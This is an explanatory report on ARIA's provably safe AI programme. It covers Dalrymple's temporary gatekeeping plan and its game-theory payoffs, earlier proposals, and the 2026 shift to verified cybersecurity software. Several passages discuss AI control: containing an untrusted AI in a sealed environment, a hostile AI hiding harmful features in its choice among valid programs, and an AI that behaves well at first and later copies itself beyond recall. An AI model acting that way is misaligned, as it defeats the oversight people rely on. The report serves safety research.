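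## Was general gatekeeping meant to be temporary or permanent?

Dalrymple meant the general restriction on superhuman AI to be temporary. Under the plan in his 2024 thesis, countries and companies would use such AI only inside gatekept systems until society had strong enough defences against rogue AI. It would then be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents". He hoped to reach that point in less than 15 years. But the thesis also describes institutions that look permanent, and some other advocates of provably safe AI proposed rules with no end date.

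### Why the plan needed an end

Dalrymple's case for cooperation depends on the restriction ending after T years, because most of the reward comes later. He doesn't consider a permanent restriction, but his formulas can be applied to one. In his ten-year example, a player who chooses safe design keeps about 66 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. If the restriction never ended, that player would keep only the 16.9 per cent that gatekept AI yields. Both sides would then do better by racing, at 0.28 each, than by holding back together, at 0.17, so the game would change from a stag hunt to a deadlock.

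With a 50 per cent accident risk, a permanent restriction would be stable only if gatekept AI delivered about 51 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, whereas Dalrymple had asked for just over 5 per cent. With a 15 per cent risk, it would have to deliver 86 per cent.

The players don't need to know the exact end date. In the same example, the wait could stretch from 10 years to about 17 before joint restraint stopped being stable. The agreement should also become easier to keep over time, because less of the wait remains. Five years in, a player making the same choice again could expect to keep about 81 per cent of the value from then on. But a government that expects another extension at every deadline in effect faces a permanent restriction, and has the same reason to race.

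### What the defences would have to achieve

The restriction would end with the acute risk period. For Dalrymple, that period ends when society becomes resilient enough to reduce the danger from rogue AIs "to an acceptable level". He doesn't require anyone to have solved the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want. Some AI released then might still be dangerous, and society's defences would have to cope with it.

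Dalrymple's model sets a very high standard for these defences. A cooperating player gets the full value of unconstrained AI from year T onwards, with no new risk of an accident when the restriction ends. The 0.6 per cent accident risk under safe design therefore has to cover the years both before and after release. Racing to release the same kind of AI without the defences carries a 50 per cent risk. So the defences, together with any progress on making AI itself safer, would have to reduce the danger more than eightyfold, and Dalrymple doesn't explain how they would do so.

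The agreement could hold even with weaker defences. In the ten-year example, joint restraint stays stable as long as the total accident risk under safe design is below about 24 per cent. Rivals could therefore have good reason to keep to a plan that ends in a very dangerous release, with a risk few people would call acceptable.

### Who would declare it safe

Dalrymple does not say who would decide that the acute risk period is over. The nearest thing in the thesis is the "sociotechnical gate", a proposed set of procedures through which diverse groups would discuss acceptable risks and make a go/no-go decision on each new deployment, release or publication. They would use the proven limits on risk to check that the expected benefits outweighed the dangers.

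These procedures would suit a new grid controller, but they would be little help in deciding whether to lift the restriction. An unconstrained AI has no certificate, so the groups would have no proven limit to work from. The procedures would also belong to a British programme, while the decision would concern every country in the agreement. In a later revision of the thesis, ARIA considered joint workshops, working groups, shared funding and exchanges of information with other countries, but none of these would give anyone the authority to end an international agreement.

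The right moment to lift the restriction also depends on how much the decision-makers value the future. Suppose they are considering one more year of restriction, during which gatekept AI would yield 16.9 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. At Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33 per cent, the delay loses about 4.2 per cent of all the value still to come. If the chance of a catastrophe after release is already below 4.2 per cent, even perfect defences a year later wouldn't make up for that loss. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the break-even chance is about 0.8 per cent. Investors and a patient government could therefore agree on the chance of a catastrophe but disagree about whether it was low enough to lift the restriction.

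### What would remain afterwards

Other parts of the 2024 thesis describe arrangements that appear permanent. Dalrymple begins by imagining advanced AI with "rigorous engineering safety measures, like society has come to expect from our critical infrastructure", and countries don't plan to abolish safety rules such as building codes after 15 years. His global assurance mechanism, through which rivals would check each other's certificates against agreed norms, also has no end date.

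The two sides of the thesis are compatible if the restriction and the use of gatekeepers are separate. A grid operator that had come to rely on a certified controller would probably keep it after the restriction ended, and other countries might still want to check its certificate. The promise to use superhuman AI only with gatekeepers would end. If everyone kept that promise, gatekeepers would cover all superhuman AI systems while it lasted. The share they covered would then fall as unconstrained systems came into use, even if the number of gatekept systems kept growing.

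Some of the defences might be permanent gatekeepers. In the scheme Ammann later described, DNA suppliers would refuse to make fragments that no antibody could neutralise. If they stopped checking once superhuman AI was unrestricted, the danger would return. Lifting the restriction on AI could therefore depend on keeping strict controls on laboratories, chips or other equipment.

### A stop-gap with a timer

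The idea of a temporary regime comes from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan that Dalrymple published in 2022 under his nickname, davidad. He asked how to build an AI that would help end the acute risk period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than those the world already faced. In 2024 he added a note that his thesis had made the post largely outdated.

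The Open Agency Architecture has the same basic parts as the later programme, but it centres on one very capable planner instead of many separate products. Representatives of different groups would negotiate the planner's goals, and a review process, perhaps a weighted vote, would decide whether to deploy it. The planner would then build defensive infrastructure on a planetary scale, handing small tasks to narrower AIs.

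Dalrymple described this as a "stop-gap". He suggested the founding coalition might limit the planner's term to "some number of decades". A longer term would give researchers more time to find a more ambitious form of alignment, but would also lock in the planner's goals for longer. He didn't think humanity should defer to such a system forever. The specification would rule out the worst outcomes and guarantee some basic goods, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. But he thought settling for this permanently would waste most of what the future could offer.

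The end of the planner's term in the 2022 plan therefore depends on progress in alignment, while the end of gatekeeping in the 2024 thesis depends on progress in defence. Under the 2024 condition, researchers would not have to work out what a fully trustworthy AI would be like, but society might release AIs whose goals nobody has verified and would have to keep defending itself against them.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly explained the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. The running periods they describe are much shorter. The planner might run for a week and a narrower AI for a minute, after which people could restart everything if they disliked the results. Developers would train each AI with a reward that turns negative if it runs past its time limit. This would give it an incentive to stop on time, but wouldn't let people stop it early.

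According to Segerie and Kolly, Dalrymple hoped to find a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone came up with a better solution. He compared this to protecting hearing, which you can do by keeping sound below 80 decibels even if you know nothing about music. Segerie and Kolly warned that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

But the regime could last indefinitely even if each planner had a time limit. If people renewed a one-week planner every Monday for 30 years, they would make more than 1,500 decisions to continue and still have the same regime. One commenter on the post took the plan to be a "stable end state" because he thought it didn't allow people to automate safety research safely. He asked what anyone could do within it, such as whether an AI could run a robot factory or do household chores.

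Those questions matter more the longer the regime lasts. Dalrymple wanted to base the specification partly on boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. He thought this could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably couldn't prevent cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Going without AI cancer treatment for a few weeks would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, but going without it for several decades would be an enormous one.

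### Proofs with no end date

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro want to require proofs for much more than AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a deadly virus. Under their scheme, the group would face a gatekeeper at every stage. The AI would release only designs it could prove safe for humans, and data-centre chips would run only certified AI programs. DNA synthesisers and drones would need a proof of safety before they could operate.

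The checks would be built into hardware as "provable contracts", secure devices that test whether an action meets a formal rule before a machine can carry it out. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a product. Under their proposal, the law would require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check, and enforcement would be automatic.

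These checks would also apply to people who download open-weight models, whom Dalrymple's two-player agreement leaves out. They would still need chips to run a model, and those chips would require a proof. The protection would be incomplete while enough older chips without the checks remained in use.

Tegmark and Omohundro set no date for ending these requirements, and their main argument doesn't imply one. They reason that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find. This holds for a completely described computer, though it doesn't show how hard the flaw would be to find or exploit. Because the argument applies to any unproved system at any time, stronger defences elsewhere wouldn't remove the need for proof. The rules could still change. For instance, a "provable meta-contract" might fix the voting procedure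 for amending a rule. Society could use that procedure to relax the requirements for drones while still requiring proof that drones meet them.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, leave more room for choice. They describe a family of methods and rank the options for world models, specifications and verification by how much safety each would provide. World models range from level 0 (no model) through level 3 (a model fully audited by human experts) to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. Verification methods go up to level 10, where the proof is short enough for a person to read and check.

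Dalrymple and colleagues recommend working on weak and strong methods at the same time, since nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems were safe, as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already do. The researchers point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. All of these comparisons suggest a lasting standard. Governments still regulate bridge building, for example, even though bridges now rarely fail.

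In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also co-wrote the paper, proposed a different kind of safeguard, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could serve as a guardrail for AIs that do act, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

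Dalrymple and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method behind Bengio's guardrail. A neural network learns how probable different theories are given the data. Its estimates should approach the correct ones as its size or training time increases, but at any given moment they could be wrong by an unknown amount. So the guardrail is not a gatekeeper in the strict sense. But it might be able to judge actions that nobody knows how to describe formally, such as giving someone advice. A company could adopt it without waiting for an international agreement, and its design includes no end date.

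| Proposal | What needs approval | For how long | By choice or by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, 2024 thesis | Superhuman AI | Until defences are adequate, ideally in under 15 years | An agreement between the leading powers |
| davidad, Open Agency Architecture | One powerful planner and the AIs that carry out its tasks | A term of perhaps some decades, until better alignment is available | A decision by the founding coalition |
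| Segerie and Kolly | The same planner and its helpers | Runs of about a week, under a specification meant to last a few weeks | An agreement between AI companies, then an international consortium |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | All artificial general intelligence, and dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesisers | No end date | Law, enforced by hardware |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | AI above a threshold of risk or capability | No end date, though single approvals may expire | A duty on developers |
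| Bengio | Actions proposed by other AIs | No end date | Possible by choice or by rule |

### How a temporary restriction might last

The advocates of a temporary regime say very little about how to end it. Under the Open Agency Architecture, the planner's term runs out unless people renew it. In the 2024 thesis, the restriction instead continues until the risk from rogue AI is acceptable, and it could continue indefinitely if nobody has the authority to decide that it is.

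Evidence would also be hard to get. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, this might mean the defences were excellent, or only that the restriction had kept dangerous AI out of use. Red teams could attack individual defences, as the hackers did in the HACMS project, but human hackers are a poor substitute for a superhuman AI. Using a contained AI as the attacker would make the test more realistic, but it would also make an escape more dangerous.

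The people deciding would also have more reason to fear lifting the restriction too early than too late. Everyone would know whom to blame for a disaster, whereas lifting it five years late would hold back medicines and inventions that nobody had yet seen. Companies that sold certified systems might lobby for an extension to keep cheaper uncertified rivals off the market, and a country that was ahead under the existing rules might do the same.

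There would also be strong pressure to end the restriction. In Dalrymple's example, the players give up about 83 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in every year of the restriction, and the amount would grow as AI improved. How long the restriction lasted could then depend on the procedure for ending the agreement. The most cautious government could keep it in place for decades if every party had to consent to ending it, while the least cautious would decide when it ended for everyone if any party could leave on its own.

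Governments could end gatekeeping gradually instead of choosing a single date. They could first exempt the uses of superhuman AI that seemed least dangerous, watch how the defences performed, and then exempt more. None of the advocates works out such a plan. A gradual exit would work for faults that appear early and do limited damage, but an AI that behaved well in the first stages and copied itself elsewhere in a later one might be impossible to recall.

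In her 2026 thesis, Ammann does not propose a general restriction or describe an acute risk period after which one would be lifted. She asks instead about the future of the tools, including who will maintain the open-source software, write its documentation and govern its standards after ARIA's funding stops in 2027.

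## Why did ARIA drop agreed gatekeeping, and what replaced it?

ARIA gave up on an agreed restriction in stages between November 2025 and May 2026, because AI was improving faster than it had expected and rival countries looked less likely to reach an agreement in time. It now funds software that comes with proofs of its security, which anyone can install without waiting for governments to agree.

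### From November 2025 to August 2026

ARIA dropped the machine-learning award first. ARIA (2025) had set aside £1 million for up to five teams to prepare bids for the single £18 million grant, and the winner was to start work in early 2026. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every bidder. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed at once. Dalrymple recalled in ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025 that it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop. The £18 million went to the tooling strand.

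In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the applications strand, which would have turned research on physical systems into working products. It also made cybersecurity the strand's main focus. In April, Dalrymple announced that he was leaving as director to work on what he calls "Alignment with Awakening", an attempt to make AI systems wise enough to be good without being forced. Ammann succeeded him. ARIA assured the tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

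ARIA said throughout that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but Ammann's May 2026 thesis dropped the aim that had made that vision so ambitious, an internationally agreed gatekeeper workflow. She wrote that timely international consensus had become "less likely" and that the programme would concentrate instead on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI.

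The last change was mostly administrative. In August, ARIA moved the programme from "Mathematics for Safe AI", one of its original research areas, to a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA says that the old area's remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* gives the new area's premise as "Trust is becoming the bottleneck to collective flourishing."

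### Would the work have happened anyway?

Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning award because, by late 2025, he expected general-purpose models to soon acquire by default many of the skills ARIA would have been paying to develop. The winner would have spent two years developing AI that could carry out the gatekeeper workflow. He pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, on which the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations.

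Later evidence supports him on software. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf models had to write both a program and a proof. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Ammann gives another example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter to the Society for Technological Advancement. General-purpose AI with no special training in proofs translated zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. In the benchmark, however, the AI was given the specifications, and Ammann says that getting them right for real systems is still hard.

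The machine-learning strand was also supposed to show that a provably safe controller could outperform uncertified ones. Better general-purpose models make that experiment cheaper, but someone still has to run it. ARIA has also cancelled the second phase of physical applications, so it no longer plans to fund the whole experiment.

Faster progress also made the original schedule too slow. In 2022, Dalrymple had estimated that his approach would take five to ten years, while the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy thought 30 to 60 years more likely. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that even five to ten years now looked too slow, because a method for keeping dangerous superintelligence out of use would already need to be ready.

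### When anyone can use the general model

ARIA gave a more puzzling reason for cancelling the physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a "deployment API" that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat API. An API is an interface that lets other software use a service. A grid company, for example, would have received a certified controller instead of access to a powerful model that could also help someone plan a cyberattack. Such a model is "dual-use", meaning it can do serious harm as well as good. ARIA says rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

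Whether the hypothesis holds determines what a gatekept product has to compete with. If companies had kept their most dangerous models to themselves, certified products might have been the public's only way to benefit from them. Once anyone can use the general model, also offering a certified controller doesn't remove the danger.

Events since then mostly support ARIA. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Filters may therefore still restrict the most dangerous abilities, but the public soon got a general-purpose model of that class.

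This undermines the idea that a safer interface would replace the general one, but it weakens the case for voluntary adoption much less. A railway that doesn't trust a chatbot to set its signals won't trust it more just because anyone can buy it.

### Why Dalrymple thinks coordination failed

Ammann doesn't explain in her thesis why consensus had become less likely. Dalrymple gave The Cognitive Revolution two reasons: China's effort to make its own advanced chips and the falling perception of risk.

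The most advanced AI chips depend on machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Dalrymple cites a Reuters report from the end of 2025 that China has a "Manhattan Project" to end this dependence. He argues that the project makes a mutual slowdown unworkable whether or not it succeeds, because Chinese leaders have good enough reason to believe it will. Presumably they would see less point in agreeing to slow down a race they might soon be able to win. ARIA had stopped the machine-learning award before the Reuters report came out, so the report can't explain that first decision.

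Dalrymple's own 2024 model gives this argument only limited support. The model assumed two equal rivals from the start, so Chinese equality alone can't break it. To see what a change in strength would do, suppose that the United States would win four races out of five, that both sides put the risk of an accident at 5 per cent, and that the other inputs are those of his ten-year example:

| Payoff | United States | China |
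|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Both race, with the United States ahead | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Both race as equals | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The United States would rather race while it is ahead, although China would prefer a deal. If new chips made China an equal, both countries would prefer joint restraint to a race. So in this case the chip project would give the United States a reason to negotiate.

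But with the perceived risk so low, either side could raise its payoff to about 0.94 by racing while the other held back. A deal would need a reliable way to detect cheating, such as counting each side's chips. That would be much harder if China made its own chips and no foreign supplier knew how many. Dalrymple doesn't make this point, but it is a stronger reason to think the project would hurt coordination.

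Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 70-odd per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent, largely because recent models had begun to give what he considers wise answers to his questions. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. British officials sound more worried. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, also wants more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Dunya News, 2026) describes a £600 million package for biosecurity, cyber defences and research, including a new laboratory to detect biological threats.

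These worries don't show that coordination is feasible. Britain can pay for better defences at home without asking China or the United States to give anything up. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of both countries. Dalrymple doubts that they would join. The accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 shows that rivals can accept some common safety controls, but no Chinese company signed it.

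Dalrymple sees two ways coordination might still happen. A frightening incident that clearly wasn't human misuse might persuade governments to stop the race, though he thinks this is unlikely. He considers an agreement against misuse more realistic. The United States and China could reserve models of Fable 5's class and above for vetted organisations, and both could keep competing in military and economic uses because each would choose who got access. Such an agreement would restrict who could use an AI without requiring any proof about what it did, so it wouldn't extend gatekeepers' coverage.

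### Releasing the product and keeping the AI inside

Dalrymple compares unsafe AI with uranium, which is dangerous in itself but useful inside a well-engineered vessel. In his account, the work now often goes like this:

1. Engineers put a powerful AI that they don't trust into a sealed computing environment with tools for writing code.
2. They give it a specification that people have checked.
3. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
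4. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
5. The engineers take the new program out and put it into use, while the AI stays inside.

The new program may contain neural networks, but only small ones that each do a single job. The large network helps to build them, and people can check what they do.

Most of this was already possible under the 2024 plan, in which only narrow products with guarantees would leave a secure facility. ARIA has dropped the expectation that countries would use powerful AI only in this way, along with its plans for a specially trained AI and a high-security organisation to run it. In a letter, Ammann tells teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". The gatekeeper is now one way to produce trustworthy software, and people can use the same AI without it.

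A valid proof still leaves the AI some freedom, because many programs can meet the same specification. A hostile AI could choose one with a harmful feature that nobody had thought to forbid. In Dalrymple's strictest design, the AI would receive only problems with a single correct answer, with extra rules to break ties. It could then only give that answer or refuse, so it couldn't hide anything in its choice of answer. ARIA doesn't require this of the cybersecurity teams and instead relies on a red team to look for flaws that their specifications don't rule out.

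The tooling strand is building software to let many AIs work on proofs at once. Its proof assistant, Kolm, is still at an early stage. It will be a database that checks proofs as contributors add to them and can import results from Lean. Dalrymple expects many of its users to be AIs. He thinks rogue AI is now unavoidable, but he hopes a larger number of well-behaved AIs will use such tools to prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition.

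Ammann relies less on AIs being good. She assumes that they can speed up verification without anyone having to trust them blindly, although she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. ARIA is funding work closer to Dalrymple's hope in a separate programme, *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million for research and infrastructure that would let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf.

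### From firewalls back to power grids

Ammann still wants verified AI to reach energy and supply chains, but by a longer route, which she plots along two axes. "Scope" is the kind of system that people can model and verify. It would widen from software with fixed rules to systems that involve chance, physical forces and neural networks. "Scale" is how close the verified work comes to real use. It starts with toy examples and moves on to components and whole systems, then to software that stays verified while its owners change it and attackers probe it.

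| Stage | Examples from the 2026 thesis | What the proof has to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels, compilers | Every input that an attacker could send |
| Concurrent and distributed software | Blockchains, databases spread over many machines | Every order in which simultaneous steps could happen |
| Hardware and the code closest to it | Processors, firmware | What the chip does with each instruction |
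| Embedded systems | Medical devices, car control units, power electronics | The physical behaviour of the device and its surroundings |
| Large operations | Grid dispatch, railway signalling, drug supply chains | Weather, equipment faults, demand and people |

The last column is an inference from the kinds of system that Ammann lists.

ARIA starts with cybersecurity because it considers the need urgent and the problem unusually well suited to proof. An attack that only sends data to a machine works by making code do something its designers didn't intend, so a proof that rules out every unintended behaviour would rule out such attacks. Dalrymple adds that researchers get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure.

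Security is another reason to extend verification to hardware. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and a flawed chip can undermine a correct program, so attackers can exploit the layers below those the proof covers. Verifying these lower layers is difficult partly because manufacturers usually define a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose. When two processors behave differently, the manual may not settle which is right. Someone has to write a precise mathematical specification before anyone can prove anything about the processor.

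The theory teams are already working on a wider scope. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects on certifying AI agents in the world, on models of events that happen in parallel, and on certificates for systems that involve chance. Other theory projects have finished.

Power grids could benefit early on this route, but from a verified firewall rather than a gatekept controller. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was such a firewall for critical infrastructure. Power and water systems used to have dedicated wires for many of their connections, but now often send the same messages over the internet. A verified firewall could ensure that an order to shut down a gas plant really came from the control room, but not that the shutdown was safe, which a certified grid controller would have to show.

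A team that later built such a controller would still need a model of the grid. The last step in the table is probably the hardest, because engineers design most of what a proof about a chip or an insulin pump has to cover, but nobody designed the weather or the habits of electricity users. Ammann suggests the goal for scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

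ARIA doesn't have much time to get that far before the programme ends, and Ammann hasn't decided whether to hold another round for applications in 2027. She expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends.

### How the new plan is supposed to spread

Ammann expects the programme to have "direct", "ecosystem" and "discursive" impact. The direct impact comes from the verified systems that ARIA funds, which users can compare with what they have now. It will be the easiest to measure, but it can't reach very far on one programme's budget.

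The ecosystem impact would come from researchers and companies that build on ARIA's open-source tools. It depends on verification becoming much cheaper and on someone maintaining the tools. The cybersecurity teams keep ownership of the software they build but must publish its specifications and proofs for outsiders to inspect. If a team hasn't taken steps to deploy its system within a year of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open release.

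Discursive impact means changing what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable. This is close to the first steps of the 2024 plan, which were to lead from a demonstration to a scientific consensus.

The history of formal methods gives some reason to doubt that demonstrations change much by themselves. DARPA's HACMS programme, led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, ended in 2017 with an impressive result. Yet Ammann concedes in her letter that formal methods are still a specialist tool and haven't become an industry standard, which she attributes largely to the time and expertise they require. If she is right, making proofs quicker and easier to produce would increase adoption more than another successful demonstration would, and progress at the AI companies might bring that about without ARIA.

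### Eight projects and a red team

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 with £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify software, and a separate red team to attack the results. It is now funding eight projects. ARIA describes them only in general terms, as ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The call divides the work into eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it has certain security properties. The red team then has a week to try to break it and to record every attempt. In the eighth week, the blue team studies the red team's report and chooses its next target with ARIA. ARIA chose short cycles because it doesn't know how quickly AI will get better at writing proofs, and it wants the targets to get harder as AI improves.

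Each blue team was to receive roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million and would typically have two to four people. ARIA expected computing to cost each team up to £200,000 per cycle on average. The schedule allows about seven cycles before the work ends in November 2027, so computing could cost up to £1.4 million, or around half of a typical grant. This approach is very different from the verification of seL4, which took years of expert labour.

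As one example target, ARIA suggested verifying the software that determines which devices may connect to each other through WireGuard, a widely used system for private, encrypted internet connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach a given machine, and that this remains true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. If an employee reported a stolen laptop, for instance, the thief couldn't use old settings to get back in. The proof would assume that the encrypted connection and the system that identifies users both work correctly.

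One week is a short time for an attack, and the hackers in HACMS had six weeks. ARIA's red team can watch the blue teams' work as they build, which gives it time to prepare, but ARIA expected it to deal with three to five teams at once.

Even a perfect proof would not prevent many common attacks. ARIA excludes cases where criminals trick employees, administrators misconfigure systems, or attackers tamper with software before it reaches the buyer. It also excludes physical side channels, such as a device's power use, that can reveal its secrets. ARIA estimates that proofs could prevent the kind of cyberattacks that account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost. On that basis, it values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide. But achieving that value would require verified software almost everywhere, and the eight projects are only a start.

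The first cycle was due to begin on 1 September, so the first red-team reports would have come in October. ARIA has announced no results from them. It is still accepting blue-team proposals, but with quarterly reviews instead of the roughly monthly reviews it first planned. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the next deadline. ARIA hasn't confirmed the dates of the following round and says it may make no awards in some rounds. A team that started in January 2027 would have time for about five cycles.

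### What a proven product leaves unsupervised

Verified software has a great advantage over the original plan because it works even against people who have agreed to nothing. A rogue AI can't exploit a flaw that the software doesn't have, regardless of who built the AI or what they promised. This makes verified software a sensible investment for a country that doesn't expect an international agreement.

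However, the defences now have to be ready much sooner. Under the 2024 plan, the leading powers would have built them while a restriction kept the most dangerous AI under control, but now ARIA has to build them while attackers' tools improve. In its call, ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Ammann compares the task with fixing the Y2K bug, when thousands of teams repaired software before the year 2000, but she acknowledges that those teams knew their deadline. They were also mostly repairing existing programs, whereas a proof may require engineers to rewrite a program from scratch.

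Verified software also does little to stop an AI from causing harm through actions it is permitted to take. Suppose a hospital runs its computers on a verified operating system behind a verified firewall, and lets an AI agent order its medicines. The agent underestimates winter demand and orders too little insulin. Every proof still holds, because no attacker got in and every program did what its specification required. Under the original scheme, the ordering system itself would have needed a certificate showing, for example, that the chance of running out of an essential drug was below some limit.

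The work on containing AI agents comes closest to supervising an AI. A verified container could guarantee that an agent reaches only the files and connections its owner has allowed. But if the owner lets it send payments, a proof about the container can't establish whether a particular payment is a good idea. Judging that would require a specification for payments and a model of their consequences, which are the hardest parts of the gatekeeper.

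Verified software could therefore be widespread while most AI activity passed through no gatekeeper. A verified component in Android would protect a phone just as well whether or not its owner used AI. The new plan does not require any AI system to pass a gatekeeper, and most uses of AI, such as asking for advice or drafting documents, never produce anything with a proof.

ARIA's criteria for the cybersecurity projects reflect this change. ARIA will judge the projects by the strength of their proofs, how well the software withstands attack, how much AI extends what a team can do, and whether anyone is likely to use the result. None of the criteria concerns how much AI activity takes place under a safety specification.

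## Who would set the rules as coverage grew?

Engineers and a regulator could write the safety specification for a single grid controller. They already decide how much spare capacity Britain holds and how far the grid's frequency may drift, and a limit on blackouts would extend that work.

If gatekeepers also ran hospitals, railways and water supplies, their specifications would together determine how much risk the public bears and who pays to reduce it. An energy regulator can judge whether halving the chance of a blackout is worth £10 on every bill, but it has no mandate to judge whether the money would do more good if spent on ambulances. The small risks that each specification permits also add up, so somebody would have to divide the total permitted risk among the sectors.

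The same people could also lose out in every sector. Someone who uses a ventilator at home depends on the grid, the phone network and the supply of medicines. If each sector chose the limit that suited its typical customer, none of the three limits would suit that person, and no regulator would see the combined effect.

In 2024, Dalrymple saw a risk that people affected by a specification would have no say in it, so he included work on collective decision-making in the programme.

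### A decision on every deployment

Under the 2024 plan, the groups that discussed acceptable risks would also decide whether each deployment went ahead. Where their goals conflicted, researchers would suggest rules for bargaining.

In October 2024, Dalrymple offered £3.4 million for this work, about 6 per cent of the programme's budget. Projects could run for up to 18 months from March 2025. He planned a further £1 million to study the programme's effects on society, with a call for proposals around late 2026.

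One of his suggestions was to adapt the "societal risk curves" used in nuclear power and aviation. Such a curve sets a maximum frequency, for each N, of accidents that kill at least N people. It might allow one accident per 100 years that kills at least one person, but only one per 100,000 years that kills at least 100. ARIA's sample specification has a single limit for harm to anyone, regardless of how many people are harmed.

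It would become impractical for the groups to decide on each deployment separately as coverage grew. If 1,000 systems renewed their certificates every year, the groups would have to make about four decisions every working day. They could instead agree on a few general rules and let officials apply them, but the results would then depend heavily on how the officials interpreted the rules.

Whichever organisation won the machine-learning award was supposed to be an early user of these procedures. Dalrymple wanted a diverse board to control its releases, with the sole mission of ensuring that the benefits of AI substantially exceeded the risks. ARIA cancelled the award before any such organisation existed.

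In her 2026 thesis, Ammann asks how to find out and combine people's preferences, including when they are only partly known. She also asks how a proof can convince outsiders without exposing secrets, and how institutions can stay accountable once they rely on verified systems, a problem she calls stewardship. The thesis no longer lists go/no-go decisions among the aims of this work. Ammann writes that the work will have succeeded if specifications are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This test is demanding because an ordinary poll can't show what people would think after reflection.

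### What the six teams have published

One of the six teams ARIA chose, led by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, works on "law-following AI". O'Keefe and three co-authors argued in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025 that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside analysis, the argument builds on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Agency law assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law, which helps stop employers from profiting from harm done in their name.

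Existing law is attractive to anyone writing specifications because legislatures have already approved it, but it is hard to turn into mathematics and may not suit AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to a machine, and that an action can be harmless when a person takes it but damaging at an AI's speed or scale. For instance, charging a car at six in the evening is legal, but a million AI agents that all started charging cars in the same second could destabilise a grid.

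Another team, at the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany, has shown how a company can prove that its system meets a public specification while keeping the system secret (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, 2026). The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the system but prevents the company from swapping it for another later. It also publishes a certificate that assigns a whole number to each state of the system. The number never rises, and it falls whenever a certain kind of unwanted step occurs. Since a whole number can't keep falling for ever, the unwanted step can't keep happening for ever. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the certificate fits the system the company committed to.

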